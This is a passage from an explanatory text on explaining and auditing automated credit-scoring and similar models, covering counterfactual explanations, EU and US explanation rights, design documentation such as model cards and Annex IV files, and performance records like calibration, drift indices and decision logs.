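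The order of the steps can also change which reasons the applicant receives. Suppose a model adds 7 points to an applicant's risk for utilisation, 6 for recent credit inquiries, 5 for a short credit history and 5 for a high balance. It also adds 4 points each for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. If the lender picks the top four inputs and then translates them into reasons, the notice will not mention late payments, and may break the rule against omitting a principal factor. If the lender groups the inputs first, late payments will be at the top with 12 points, and the notice will better explain why the model rated her a bad risk.

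### What would have changed the decision

Refused applicants may care more about what they would need to change than about which factors counted. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving applicants counterfactual explanations, such as a statement that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. A company can give this kind of explanation without revealing how its model works. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

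To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change that produces the desired output. Formally, it looks for the altered case x′ that minimises:

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's actual case, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two cases. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate the distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by a measure of how widely that input varies in the data, and add up the results. Without this adjustment, a change of one euro in income would count as much as one extra missed payment.

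The example lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more, and its applicant scores 81. Suppose the typical spread is 0.2 for utilisation and 1 for missed payments. Three of the changes that would get her the loan are:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 0.9 to 0.53 | 49.9 | 1.85 |
| Missed payments from 2 to 0 | 37 | 2 |
| Utilisation to 0.8 and missed payments to 1 | 46 | 1.5 |

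All three statements are true, but she can act only on the first, by paying down her card. She can't undo the payments she missed. Yet the program would choose the third change because it has the shortest distance. To give her useful advice, the lender has to specify in the program which inputs she can change, in which direction and by how much.

These restrictions make a counterfactual more useful as advice but less complete as an explanation. The lender would tell her to bring utilisation below about 53% but would not mention the missed payments, although they raised her score considerably. This advice could not replace a US notice if missed payments were a principal reason for the refusal.

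In a second task, Blattner and colleagues asked the companies to find each refused applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The researchers told the companies which inputs could change in that time and by how much they usually changed. For the XGBoost model, the companies proposed an average of 62 changes per applicant, which would have got 36% of applicants approved. The most successful tool would have got 98% approved, but with an average of 235 changes. The least successful kept to four changes and would have got 7% approved.

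The logistic regression was easier. The companies' proposals averaged eight changes and got 80% of applicants approved. One tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any in a year of real data.

The suggested changes also differed from the reasons. For XGBoost, the typical applicant's four reasons shared only one input with her suggested changes, and for 37% of applicants they shared none. A lender that treated its principal reasons as advice on how to get approved would often mislead applicants.

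Blattner and colleagues do not regard these results as an argument against complex models, because a simple model may leave out many of the ways a person's finances could improve. They also note that one change often leads to another. An applicant who paid off her credit card with a personal loan would lower her utilisation but raise her other debts, so her risk might fall by much less than the counterfactual suggested. Rerunning the model on one altered input cannot predict what else she will do or guarantee that the lender will still use the same model and threshold when she reapplies.

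### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions but doesn't prescribe a list of principal reasons. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment supplied by Dun & Bradstreet. The court had already decided, in OQ's case against SCHUFA, that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so an agency can't always leave the explanation to the lender.

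The court held that the company must explain, concisely and in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result.

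This comes close to accepting sensitivity analysis as an explanation, but the court did not specify which inputs the company must vary, by how much, or whether it must vary them together. The lender described earlier, which refuses applicants for either high utilisation or missed payments, could correctly tell an applicant with both that changing either one alone would not change the decision. A meaningful explanation would have to include the effect of changing both.

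The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. SCHUFA had decided for itself that the weights in its score were secret and refused to give them to OQ. After this ruling, a company can no longer make that decision alone, though the customer may still not see the information.

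Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to ask an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, although the European Commission later proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

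The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are aimed at cases without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when an employee makes the final decision using a model's output. In such a case, sensitivity analysis can show how the model's score would have changed with different inputs, but a bank must also be able to describe how much the employee relied on the score and what else the employee considered.

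### Whether reasons help people find mistakes

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. The FCA tested this in an online experiment in which participants judged AI-assisted credit decisions after seeing different kinds of explanation. Some decisions contained errors caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the model's logic. The kind of explanation significantly affected how well participants judged the decisions, but the effects varied with the type of error in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

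One form of notice may not serve every purpose. A US notice that lists "missed payments" is useful to an applicant who has never missed one, because she can ask the lender to correct its records. An applicant who did miss payments can't tell from the same notice whether the model treats them sensibly. She would need information about other applicants and about how the developers chose and tested the input.

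A settlement in Massachusetts involved both kinds of problem. In July 2025, the state's attorney general announced that Earnest, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations about its lending, including its use of AI models. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to give some refused applicants accurate reasons and had not tested its models for discriminatory effects. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

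Such an applicant would have learned from even an accurate notice only that her college's default rate had counted against her. She would not have learned why Earnest chose that input, whether it had considered others, or how the input affected applicants from different groups. The settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies for its AI models and to test the models for unfair outcomes, which would give investigators a record to examine for information missing from an applicant's notice.

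## Records of how a model was designed

A design record is the set of documents that describe a model's purpose, the data and methods its developers used, and their reasons for choosing them. Investigators need this account from the developers to learn why a lender chose a particular input, such as the default rate at an applicant's college. The record's most important readers are people who did not work on the model, such as a supervisor, a court's expert or a validator who joins the firm years later. It should contain enough detail for them to understand and dispute the developers' choices.

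### What a stranger needs to know

| Part of the record | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Is the firm using the model for the decision its developers had in mind? |
| Data and their gaps | Which kinds of applicant do the data represent poorly? |
| Inputs used and rejected | Why does the model use this fact about people, and what did the developers leave out? |
| Target variable | What exactly does the score predict? |
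| Training method | Could another analyst rebuild the same model? |
| Alternatives tried | Would a simpler or fairer model have done about as well? |
| Known limits | For whom, and in what conditions, is the score unreliable? |
| Later changes | Which version scored this applicant, and how did it differ from the one that validators approved? |

The target variable is the outcome that the developers train the model to predict. A lender might count a borrower as in default when a payment is 30 days late, or only when it is 90 days late. A model trained on the first definition penalises people who pay late but always pay. An analyst who changes the inputs and watches the score cannot tell which definition the developers used.

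Loan data also do not show whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. If the lender has always refused people with very high utilisation, its model is based on little evidence about them.

For the example lender, the entry for card utilisation might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the record | Entry for card utilisation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Shows how close an applicant is to her credit limit, as a sign of financial strain |
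| Data and their gaps | Latest monthly statement, from a credit agency. Covers loans made from 2019 to 2022. No outcomes for refused applicants, and only 140 borrowers above 95% |
| Rejected inputs | Card balance in euros, because it mostly followed income. Average utilisation over 12 months, which predicted slightly better but was unavailable for 30% of applicants |
| Target variable | A payment at least 90 days late within two years of the loan |
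| Training method | We fitted the points to 20,000 past loans. We then added the 20-point surcharge by hand, because borrowers with both high utilisation and missed payments defaulted more often than their points predicted |
| Alternatives tried | Starting the surcharge at 70%, 80% or 90%. The last two did equally well on loans we had kept aside for testing. We chose 80% because it matched our existing credit policy |
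| Known limits | Overstates strain for people who clear their balance every month. A higher credit limit lowers the score even if the debt stays the same |
| Later changes | Version 3, March 2026: applicants without a card now have their own category instead of counting as 0% |

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who uses 85% of her limit and has missed one payment. She scores 67.5, and the cut-off is 50. If the surcharge started at 90%, she would score 47.5 and get the loan. Sensitivity analysis would reveal the jump at 80%. But she would need the record to learn that the developers chose 80% over 90% for convenience, though both were equally accurate.

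### Why the rules are as they are

Selbst and Barocas base their case for documentation on the difference between inscrutable models, whose rules people can't understand, and nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can understand without seeing a good reason for them. Explanations of individual outputs address only inscrutability. A borrower who learns that missed payments raised her risk score will probably accept the rule, but only because she can supply the reason herself.

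Intuition is a poor guide to machine learning, which firms value partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. Given a correct explanation of an output from the earlier model that rewards holiday spending, people would find its rule absurd unless they knew that the developers had no figures for long-term debt. People can also accept a rule too readily, because it is easy to think of a plausible story for one that the data barely support.

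Selbst and Barocas look for the justification of a model's rules in how the model was developed, which no account of a single output can replace. Two lenders could end up with identical formulas, and so get the same results on every test, even though one compared ten alternatives for accuracy and fairness and the other tried nothing else.

This is a convincing argument for keeping design records, but they only cover why the model was built as it was, and a refused applicant wants to know why it produced her result. The example lender can use its file to justify counting both utilisation and missed payments. The file doesn't show how much each contributed to the score of the applicant who got 81, or what she would have to change to get the loan, so someone has to run the model on her case to find out.

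A record also explains less when a model's rules come from training rather than from its developers. The example lender's developers added the surcharge by hand, so they could write down why. In a neural network, a similar jump could emerge from training without anyone choosing or noticing it. The developers could document the data, the target variable and the training method, but they would have no reason of their own for the jump. They could use this record to defend the procedure as a whole, but a reviewer would still need tests to find the jump and judge whether it was sensible.

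Developers also have an interest in how their records read. A developer who writes that a 90% cut-off did equally well gives an applicant's lawyer a useful argument, and so may be tempted to leave that line out or to think of a better reason for the chosen cut-off than convenience. Bordt and colleagues found the same conflict of interest in explanations from a bank that expects a challenge.

An auditor can check part of the record by rebuilding the model from the stored code, data and random seed. If the rebuilt model gives the same scores, the description of the method is probably accurate. The auditor could also rerun the 90% alternative to see how well it performed. But rebuilding can't confirm the developers' motives or uncover an alternative that they tried and never wrote down. An entry is more credible if the developers wrote it when they made the choice than if they wrote it after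 a complaint.

### From datasheets to Annex IV

Researchers proposed three influential formats in 2018 and 2019. Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled datasheets for datasets on those that come with electronic components. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, and suitable uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, which are short summaries of trained models. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes them as covering intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Researchers at IBM designed FactSheets for whole AI services, which may combine several models. They borrowed the idea from manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard.

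Model cards have no standard section for options the developers rejected. Their main readers are deciding whether to use a model, and care more about what it does than about what its developers might have built instead. Efforts to standardise model cards continue. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), for example, compares existing cards with the templates in a draft standard from September 2025.

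The EU's AI Act makes documentation a legal duty for the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the firms that develop them or put their own name on them. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the minimum contents. These are the points that bear most directly on design:

| Point | What the provider must document |
|---|---|
| 1(a) | The system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones |
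| 2(a) | The methods and steps of development, including any use of pre-trained systems or tools from other firms |
| 2(b) | The system's general logic; the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, including assumptions about the people it will assess; what it optimises for and how relevant its parameters are; and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements |
| 2(d) | Where relevant, the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them |
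| 2(f) | Where applicable, changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance |
| 3 | The system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| 4 | Why the performance measures suit the system |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime |

The annex also requires test reports and logs, which belong to the performance record covered in the next section.

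Point 2(b) comes closest to what Selbst and Barocas want, because it requires the reasons for design choices. However, Annex IV does not expressly ask for rejected inputs or alternative models. The example lender could give its credit policy as the reason for choosing 80% and not mention that 90% did equally well. The duty to describe trade-offs would not necessarily require the lender to disclose this, because it covers only trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to comply with the Act.

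Providers write this file for national authorities and the outside bodies that assess some systems before they go on the market. Annex IV does not give a refused applicant access to it. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can obtain the file through the authority that supervises the market if they need it for their work. Complaining to such a body may therefore be an applicant's best chance of having someone examine the reasons for a rule.

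These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason.

Many existing models may never need an Annex IV file. A system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the provider can also supply more units of the same model without new duties if the design stays the same. A bank could keep using an undocumented credit model for years, and improving it might trigger the duty to document it.

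The 2026 regulation also lets smaller firms use a simplified form for the required information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this option is now open to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A specialist supplier of credit models could easily qualify. The form must cover the same elements as the full documentation, so its value to an auditor will depend on how much space it gives firms to explain the reasons for their design choices.

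European Union rules should make it easier for firms that build on other companies' models to get the information they need. If a bank turns a general-purpose tool into a credit-scoring system, it becomes the provider and must write the file. The original developer must then disclose known limitations and failure modes, give the bank access for testing, and supply enough technical documentation for the bank to assess compliance. Developers are exempt if they have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

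### The insurance authority's Opinion

Motor insurance pricing and fraud detection are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but insurers still have to manage the models they use for them. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed these uses in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* of 6 August 2025. The opinion explains how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk.

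Under the Opinion, insurers should be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully. They may use tools such as LIME and SHAP if they document and address the tools' assumptions and limitations. For an attribution, the documentation should include the choice of reference case.

EIOPA makes an exception for systems that are too complex to explain fully, such as those that process images, video or text. If an insurer has no suitable alternative to such a system, it should add other safeguards where necessary, including stronger guardrails and more human oversight. To rely on this exception, an insurer needs a record of the alternatives it tried. Without one, a supervisor can't tell whether a simpler pricing model would have been good enough.

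These safeguards reduce the risk of a bad decision but do not supply the missing explanation. An employee who reviews claims may catch one that the system wrongly flagged as fraud, but be unable to tell the customer why it was flagged. EIOPA still says that insurers should, on request, explain in simple language how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects a customer. It also says that insurers should be able to give supervisors and auditors a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how the system functions. An insurer that invokes the exception could do this only in part, and the Opinion does not specify how much would be enough.

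An annex to the Opinion gives a template with eleven types of record for higher-risk uses. Five of them deal mainly with design:

- Reasons for using AI: the business objective and how the insurer built it into the system.
- Data collection: how the insurer selected, collected and labelled the data, and how it looked for bias.
- Data preparation: the variables and their ranges, how the insurer constructed any new variables, and what it intended them to capture.
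- Technical choices: why the insurer chose one type of algorithm and not others, the model's limits, and any trade-offs involving ethics or explainability.
- Code and data: the code of every model in use and, for high-impact applications, the training data and settings, including random seeds.

The other six cover computer systems, staff, later data improvements, performance, security and the assessment of the system's impact. The template is more explicit about alternatives than Annex IV, because it includes the insurer's reasons for not choosing other algorithms. But an expert group drew it up in 2021 only as an illustration, and insurers don't have to follow it. If storing all the training data is too burdensome, they can keep the model auditable in another way.

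EIOPA maintains that the Opinion creates no new requirements. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, questioned whether the consultation draft supported this claim. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) welcomed the template's examples but asked for "reasonable expectations around reproducibility and long-term data storage". The concern about cost is fair, but a firm that deletes its training data also removes an auditor's most direct way to check the firm's account of how it built the model.

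### How good the records are

Banks and insurers rarely publish their design records, so most of the evidence on the quality of such records comes from public model cards, many of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

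About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only 30% of the limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards, discussed limits in the data. Limitations sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, appearing in 39% of their cards. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also found that more popular models had more complete cards.

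A newer count suggests little improvement. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program found technical limitations for 16.7% of them, information about datasets for 39.4% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their similar figures for limitations can be compared only roughly. The program also found no statement of intended use for any model, probably because of a fault in how it extracts information.

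Almost every model in the newer study had something in its description field, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.2%) were meaningful, and the rest were placeholders. A supervisor who checks only that a firm has filled in every heading could mistake placeholders for real documentation on a larger scale.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better documentation in a much smaller sample of 100 cards. Over 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable, though only about 20% covered interpretability. The results seem to depend heavily on which models researchers pick and what they count as documentation. None of these three studies had a category for the reasons behind design choices, so they do not measure the part of the record that Selbst and Barocas consider essential.

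A full record is also weak evidence of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 model cards by hand and found only a weak positive correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

All these cards are voluntary, and many come from hobbyists or researchers. A bank that must show its file to a supervisor has stronger reasons to complete it, but also to word it carefully. The studies can't show which effect is larger.

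There is even less evidence on whether documentation improves decisions. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of models, with no clear effect in the other. More downloads show that a card attracts users, but they don't show whether those users choose the right model or use it properly.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 papers with empirical findings. They found many plausible ways documentation could improve governance but limited direct evidence that it does. In one study, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled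 to turn their concerns into concrete plans.

The review also helps explain why records are often poor. Organisations tend to neglect documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it, and staff expect more credit for products than for paperwork. Under time pressure, they sometimes copy text from another system's documentation. If they put off writing, they forget details and have to reconstruct them later, which is slow and error-prone. Annex IV should make firms take documentation more seriously, although Winecoff and Bogen warn that people who document mainly to comply may miss ethical problems that no rule yet covers.

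Developers often want to automate documentation, and software can easily record a model's version, settings and data sources. Recording why someone made a choice is much harder to automate, so people have to write that part and keep it up to date. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the information most important for managing risk could therefore be the most likely to go out of date. The example lender's file might still contain a justification of the 80% cut-off based on loans from 2019, long after an update had changed the cut-off to 70%.

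## Records of how a model performs

A performance record consists of the test results, monitoring reports and logs that show how a model has behaved. A lender needs a record with recent results to check whether a cut-off that the model's developers justified with loans from 2019 still separates good borrowers from bad ones.

Most of the record covers many cases at once and helps establish whether a model works and within what limits. Firms also need a log of individual decisions, which matters most to people disputing a decision made about them.

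### Measures of performance

| Part of the record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test on unseen data | Whether the model predicts well for people outside its training data | Whether it will work in later years |
| Test on later data | Whether it still worked after conditions changed | Whether it will survive the next change |
| Ranking ability | Whether riskier borrowers tend to get higher scores | Whether the predicted probabilities are right |
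| Calibration | Whether predicted probabilities match actual default rates | Why one person got a particular score |
| Error rates by group | Whether some groups suffer more mistakes | What causes the difference |
| Back-test | Whether predictions made in actual use came true | How refused applicants would have behaved |
| Staff overrides | How often employees reject the model's output | Whether the employees were right |
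| Drift monitoring | Whether current applicants resemble earlier ones | Whether the predictions have got worse |

A model with enough adjustable values can reproduce the outcomes in its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly for new cases. Developers therefore keep some past cases out of training and test the model on those. For a loan model, a random sample of loans from the same period is a fairly easy test, because those borrowers lived through the same economic conditions as the ones in the training data. Training on loans from 2019 to 2021 and testing on loans from 2022 is a harder test and closer to actual use.

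Test results lose value if developers also use them to choose between versions. If they try 50 versions and keep the one that does best, part of its lead is probably luck. An auditor needs to know how often the developers used the test data before they reported a result.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to one who did not. Blattner and colleagues used it to compare their credit models. A model can rank borrowers well and still give the wrong probabilities. If a lender doubled every prediction of an accurate model, the ranking would stay the same, but only 5% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% would default. Conversely, a model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be right on average but couldn't rank them.

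Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. For example, a model that is wrong about 10% of 1,000 borrowers could be wrong about 72 of the 900 in a larger group (8%) and 28 of the 100 in a smaller one (28%).

Back-testing compares the predictions that a firm actually used with what later happened. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. If the model is accurate, about five should default. Even then, if defaults are independent, there is about a 3% chance of ten or more. With 10,000 independent customers, twice the expected number of defaults would be practically impossible unless the predictions were too low. In a recession, however, many customers default together,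 which makes large misses more likely.

To back-test its refusals in this way, the lender has to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which leads to some extra defaults.

An override occurs when an employee rejects the model's output, for example by approving an applicant whose predicted risk is above the cut-off. Frequent overrides in one direction may mean that employees know something the model lacks, or that they favour certain customers. The lender can check by comparing how those loans turned out with what the model predicted. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because employees may have reviewed each case and agreed with the model, or they may have stopped reviewing cases.

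### A score that is right for the group

Suppose the example lender finds that 20 of every 100 borrowers with a score of 40 default. A score of 40 then corresponds to a 20% risk, and the lender has good grounds for treating it that way. But applicants can reach that score by different routes:

| Applicant | Card utilisation | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2 | 10 + 6 + 24 = 40 |
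| Second | 60% | 1 | 10 + 18 + 12 = 40 |
| Third | 100% | 0 | 10 + 30 + 0 = 40 |

Three applicants each received 40 points. Missed payments account for most of the first applicant's points and none of the third's. The calibration result is the same for all three, so it cannot be used to explain why any one of them received 40.

A model can be well calibrated across everyone with the same score and still be wrong about particular kinds of applicant. If it gives a 20% risk of default to equal numbers of borrowers with three different combinations of inputs, and 10%, 20% and 30% of them default respectively, the overall default rate matches the score. But the score overstates the first group's risk and understates the third's. The lender could discover this by checking calibration separately for each combination. With 250 inputs, however, almost every applicant has a unique combination, so most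 groups would contain only one person, which is too few to measure a default rate.

### Watching for drift

Back-tests take time, because a lender that predicts defaults over 12 months must wait 12 months for the outcomes. In the meantime, it can check for drift, meaning a change in the data that enter the model or in how those data relate to the outcome. The most widely used measure of a change in the applicants is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores, or the values of one input, into bands and calculates:

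PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of people in band j when the developers built the model, Pⱼ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose two score bands each held half of the applicants, and now hold 60% and 40%:

| Band | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 50% | 60% | 0.1 × ln(1.2) = 0.018 |
| High scores | 50% | 40% | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
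| Total | 100% | 100% | About 0.04 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The 60/40 split therefore counts as no substantial change. One band would have to grow to about 66% of applicants for the index to reach 0.1, and to about 74% for it to reach 0.25.

Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these cut-offs are hard to justify statistically because they ignore the number of applicants and the number of bands. A 60/40 split gives an index of 0.04 whether there are 100 applicants or 10,000. With 100 applicants, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time in an unchanged population. With 10,000, chance could not plausibly explain it. More bands make false alarms more likely. If an analyst sorts 100 applicants from an unchanged population into ten equal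 bands, the index will exceed 0.1 more than one time in three. The index becomes infinite if a band that used to contain applicants is now empty, or if a band that used to be empty now contains some.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the proportion of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although few practitioners would care about such a small change. They propose measuring the size of the change relative to its normal spread, and recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The 60/40 split scores 0.2, so it is important by this rule of thumb but unimportant by another. As with reference cases, the firm should choose its measure and cut-off before it sees the results.

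A high index shows only that something changed. Suppose a new lender checks many people's credit files before a marketing campaign. Each check adds an enquiry to the file, and a model that counts enquiries rates those people as riskier, although their actual risk has not changed. The index would rise, but someone would still have to find the cause.

A low index can also be falsely reassuring. If unemployment rises, applicants with the same recorded characteristics may default more often, but the index will not change. Checking one input at a time can also miss changes in how inputs combine. Suppose 20% of the example lender's applicants use more than 80% of their credit limit, and half of all applicants have missed a payment. At first the two are unrelated, so 10% of applicants have both problems. Later, the overall percentages are the same, but everyone who uses more than 80% of their limit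 has also missed a payment. The index for each input is still zero, but twice as many applicants now get the 20-point surcharge. An index calculated on the scores would be more likely to reveal this.

### The log of a single decision

None of these statistics can settle what happened to one applicant. For that, a reviewer has to rerun her decision exactly, which requires the following information:

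| What to store | Example | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as they entered the model | Utilisation 90%, two missed payments | If a credit agency later removes one missed payment, a rerun on current data gives 69 instead of 81 |
| Model version | Version 3 | Another version may treat the same inputs differently |
| Settings | Cut-off of 50, rules that run before scoring, any random seed | The score alone does not determine the decision |
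| Output | Score of 81, refusal | The reviewer compares the rerun with it |
| Human action | An employee confirmed the refusal and noted why | Rerunning the model cannot reproduce an employee's judgement |

The firm must store the inputs as the model received them, after any cleaning or conversion. If its database turns an unknown payment history into −1 but the log contains only "unknown", a reviewer could not tell from the log why the score was oddly low. The firm must also keep the old model and the code that prepares its data, since a version number is useless if nobody can run that version. A bank that rents a model needs its supplier to keep both.

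If the rerun gives 81 again, the reviewer has good evidence that this version of the model produced the recorded score from the recorded inputs. If it gives a different score, the log is incomplete, someone has altered it, or the model includes randomness that the firm did not record. Either result is useful in a dispute over what happened.

A successful rerun from the log only reproduces the original score. To learn what the score depended on, the reviewer has to change the inputs and run the model again, choosing how much to change each input and which reference case to use. The log makes these tests more trustworthy because they start from the applicant's actual case rather than a reconstruction of it.

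A log can also contain intermediate steps. In the example of Alice, where the program checks an applicant's gender before her credit, these steps show which check led to the refusal. A neural network's intermediate steps are long lists of numbers, and a firm could store them all without anyone being able to read a reason from them.

### What the AI Act requires firms to log

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but gives few details. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

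Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a person out of a crowd by their face. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the article does not expressly require logs of the inputs, model version or output of each decision. A provider might comply with logs that lack the detail needed to rerun a decision exactly, but it would have to show that they served the three purposes.

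Article 19, in the copy published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The online guide *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

If the example lender deleted its logs after six months, it could not compare most of its predictions with the outcomes, because it counts a default at any time within two years. A bank that provides its own system must keep the logs as part of the records it holds under financial services law, which may require a longer period. One reason not to keep logs forever is that each contains private details of someone's finances.

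For credit scoring, the logging duties start on 2 December 2027, the same postponed date as the Annex IV file. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

### What medical device makers disclose

Medical devices provide unusually good evidence about performance records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the devices it authorises. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA gives opacity as one reason to test models thoroughly. A model may use patients' demographic group as a shortcut if one group was more likely to have a disease in the training data, and people may struggle to spot this in a complex model. Reporting results separately for each group can reveal the resulting errors.

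The draft recommends that makers:

- generally test on data from different sites than those used for development, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate
- keep the test data away from the developers
- report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment
- record which version of the device they used for each patient in a study
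- explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they release

It also suggests calibration and ranking analyses for devices that predict a patient's future health. It suggests testing devices that assist a doctor together with the doctor, since an accurate device can still mislead its user. Makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release, when changes in patients or equipment can make results worse without anyone noticing.

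The guidance is still a draft and would not be binding even in final form. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency has already finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which lets device makers get planned changes authorised in advance. Because a device may then go through several versions under one authorisation, it is more important to record which version produced each result.

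Some software for doctors does not count as a medical device and so is not subject to FDA review. One condition for this exclusion is that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and do not rely primarily on them. The FDA explains this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January.

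According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software or its labelling should describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also flag any missing or unexpected patient data. This applies even if the software is complex or its workings are secret. The FDA thinks doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the particular patient, but it allows makers to meet the condition in other ways.

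The guidance accepts documentation and test results as a large part of the "basis" for a recommendation. A doctor who reads that a model was right about 90% of patients like hers can decide how much weight to give it, but she can't check whether its output for this patient is well founded. The FDA partly deals with this by excluding urgent decisions, because a doctor under time pressure is more likely to follow the software uncritically (automation bias). Software that analyses medical images also remains a device, whatever its maker discloses.

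The published summaries fall well short of what the draft guidance recommends. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined summaries for 691 devices and found these gaps:

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| When the data were collected | 55.9% |
| Number of sites | 81.6% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 95.5% |

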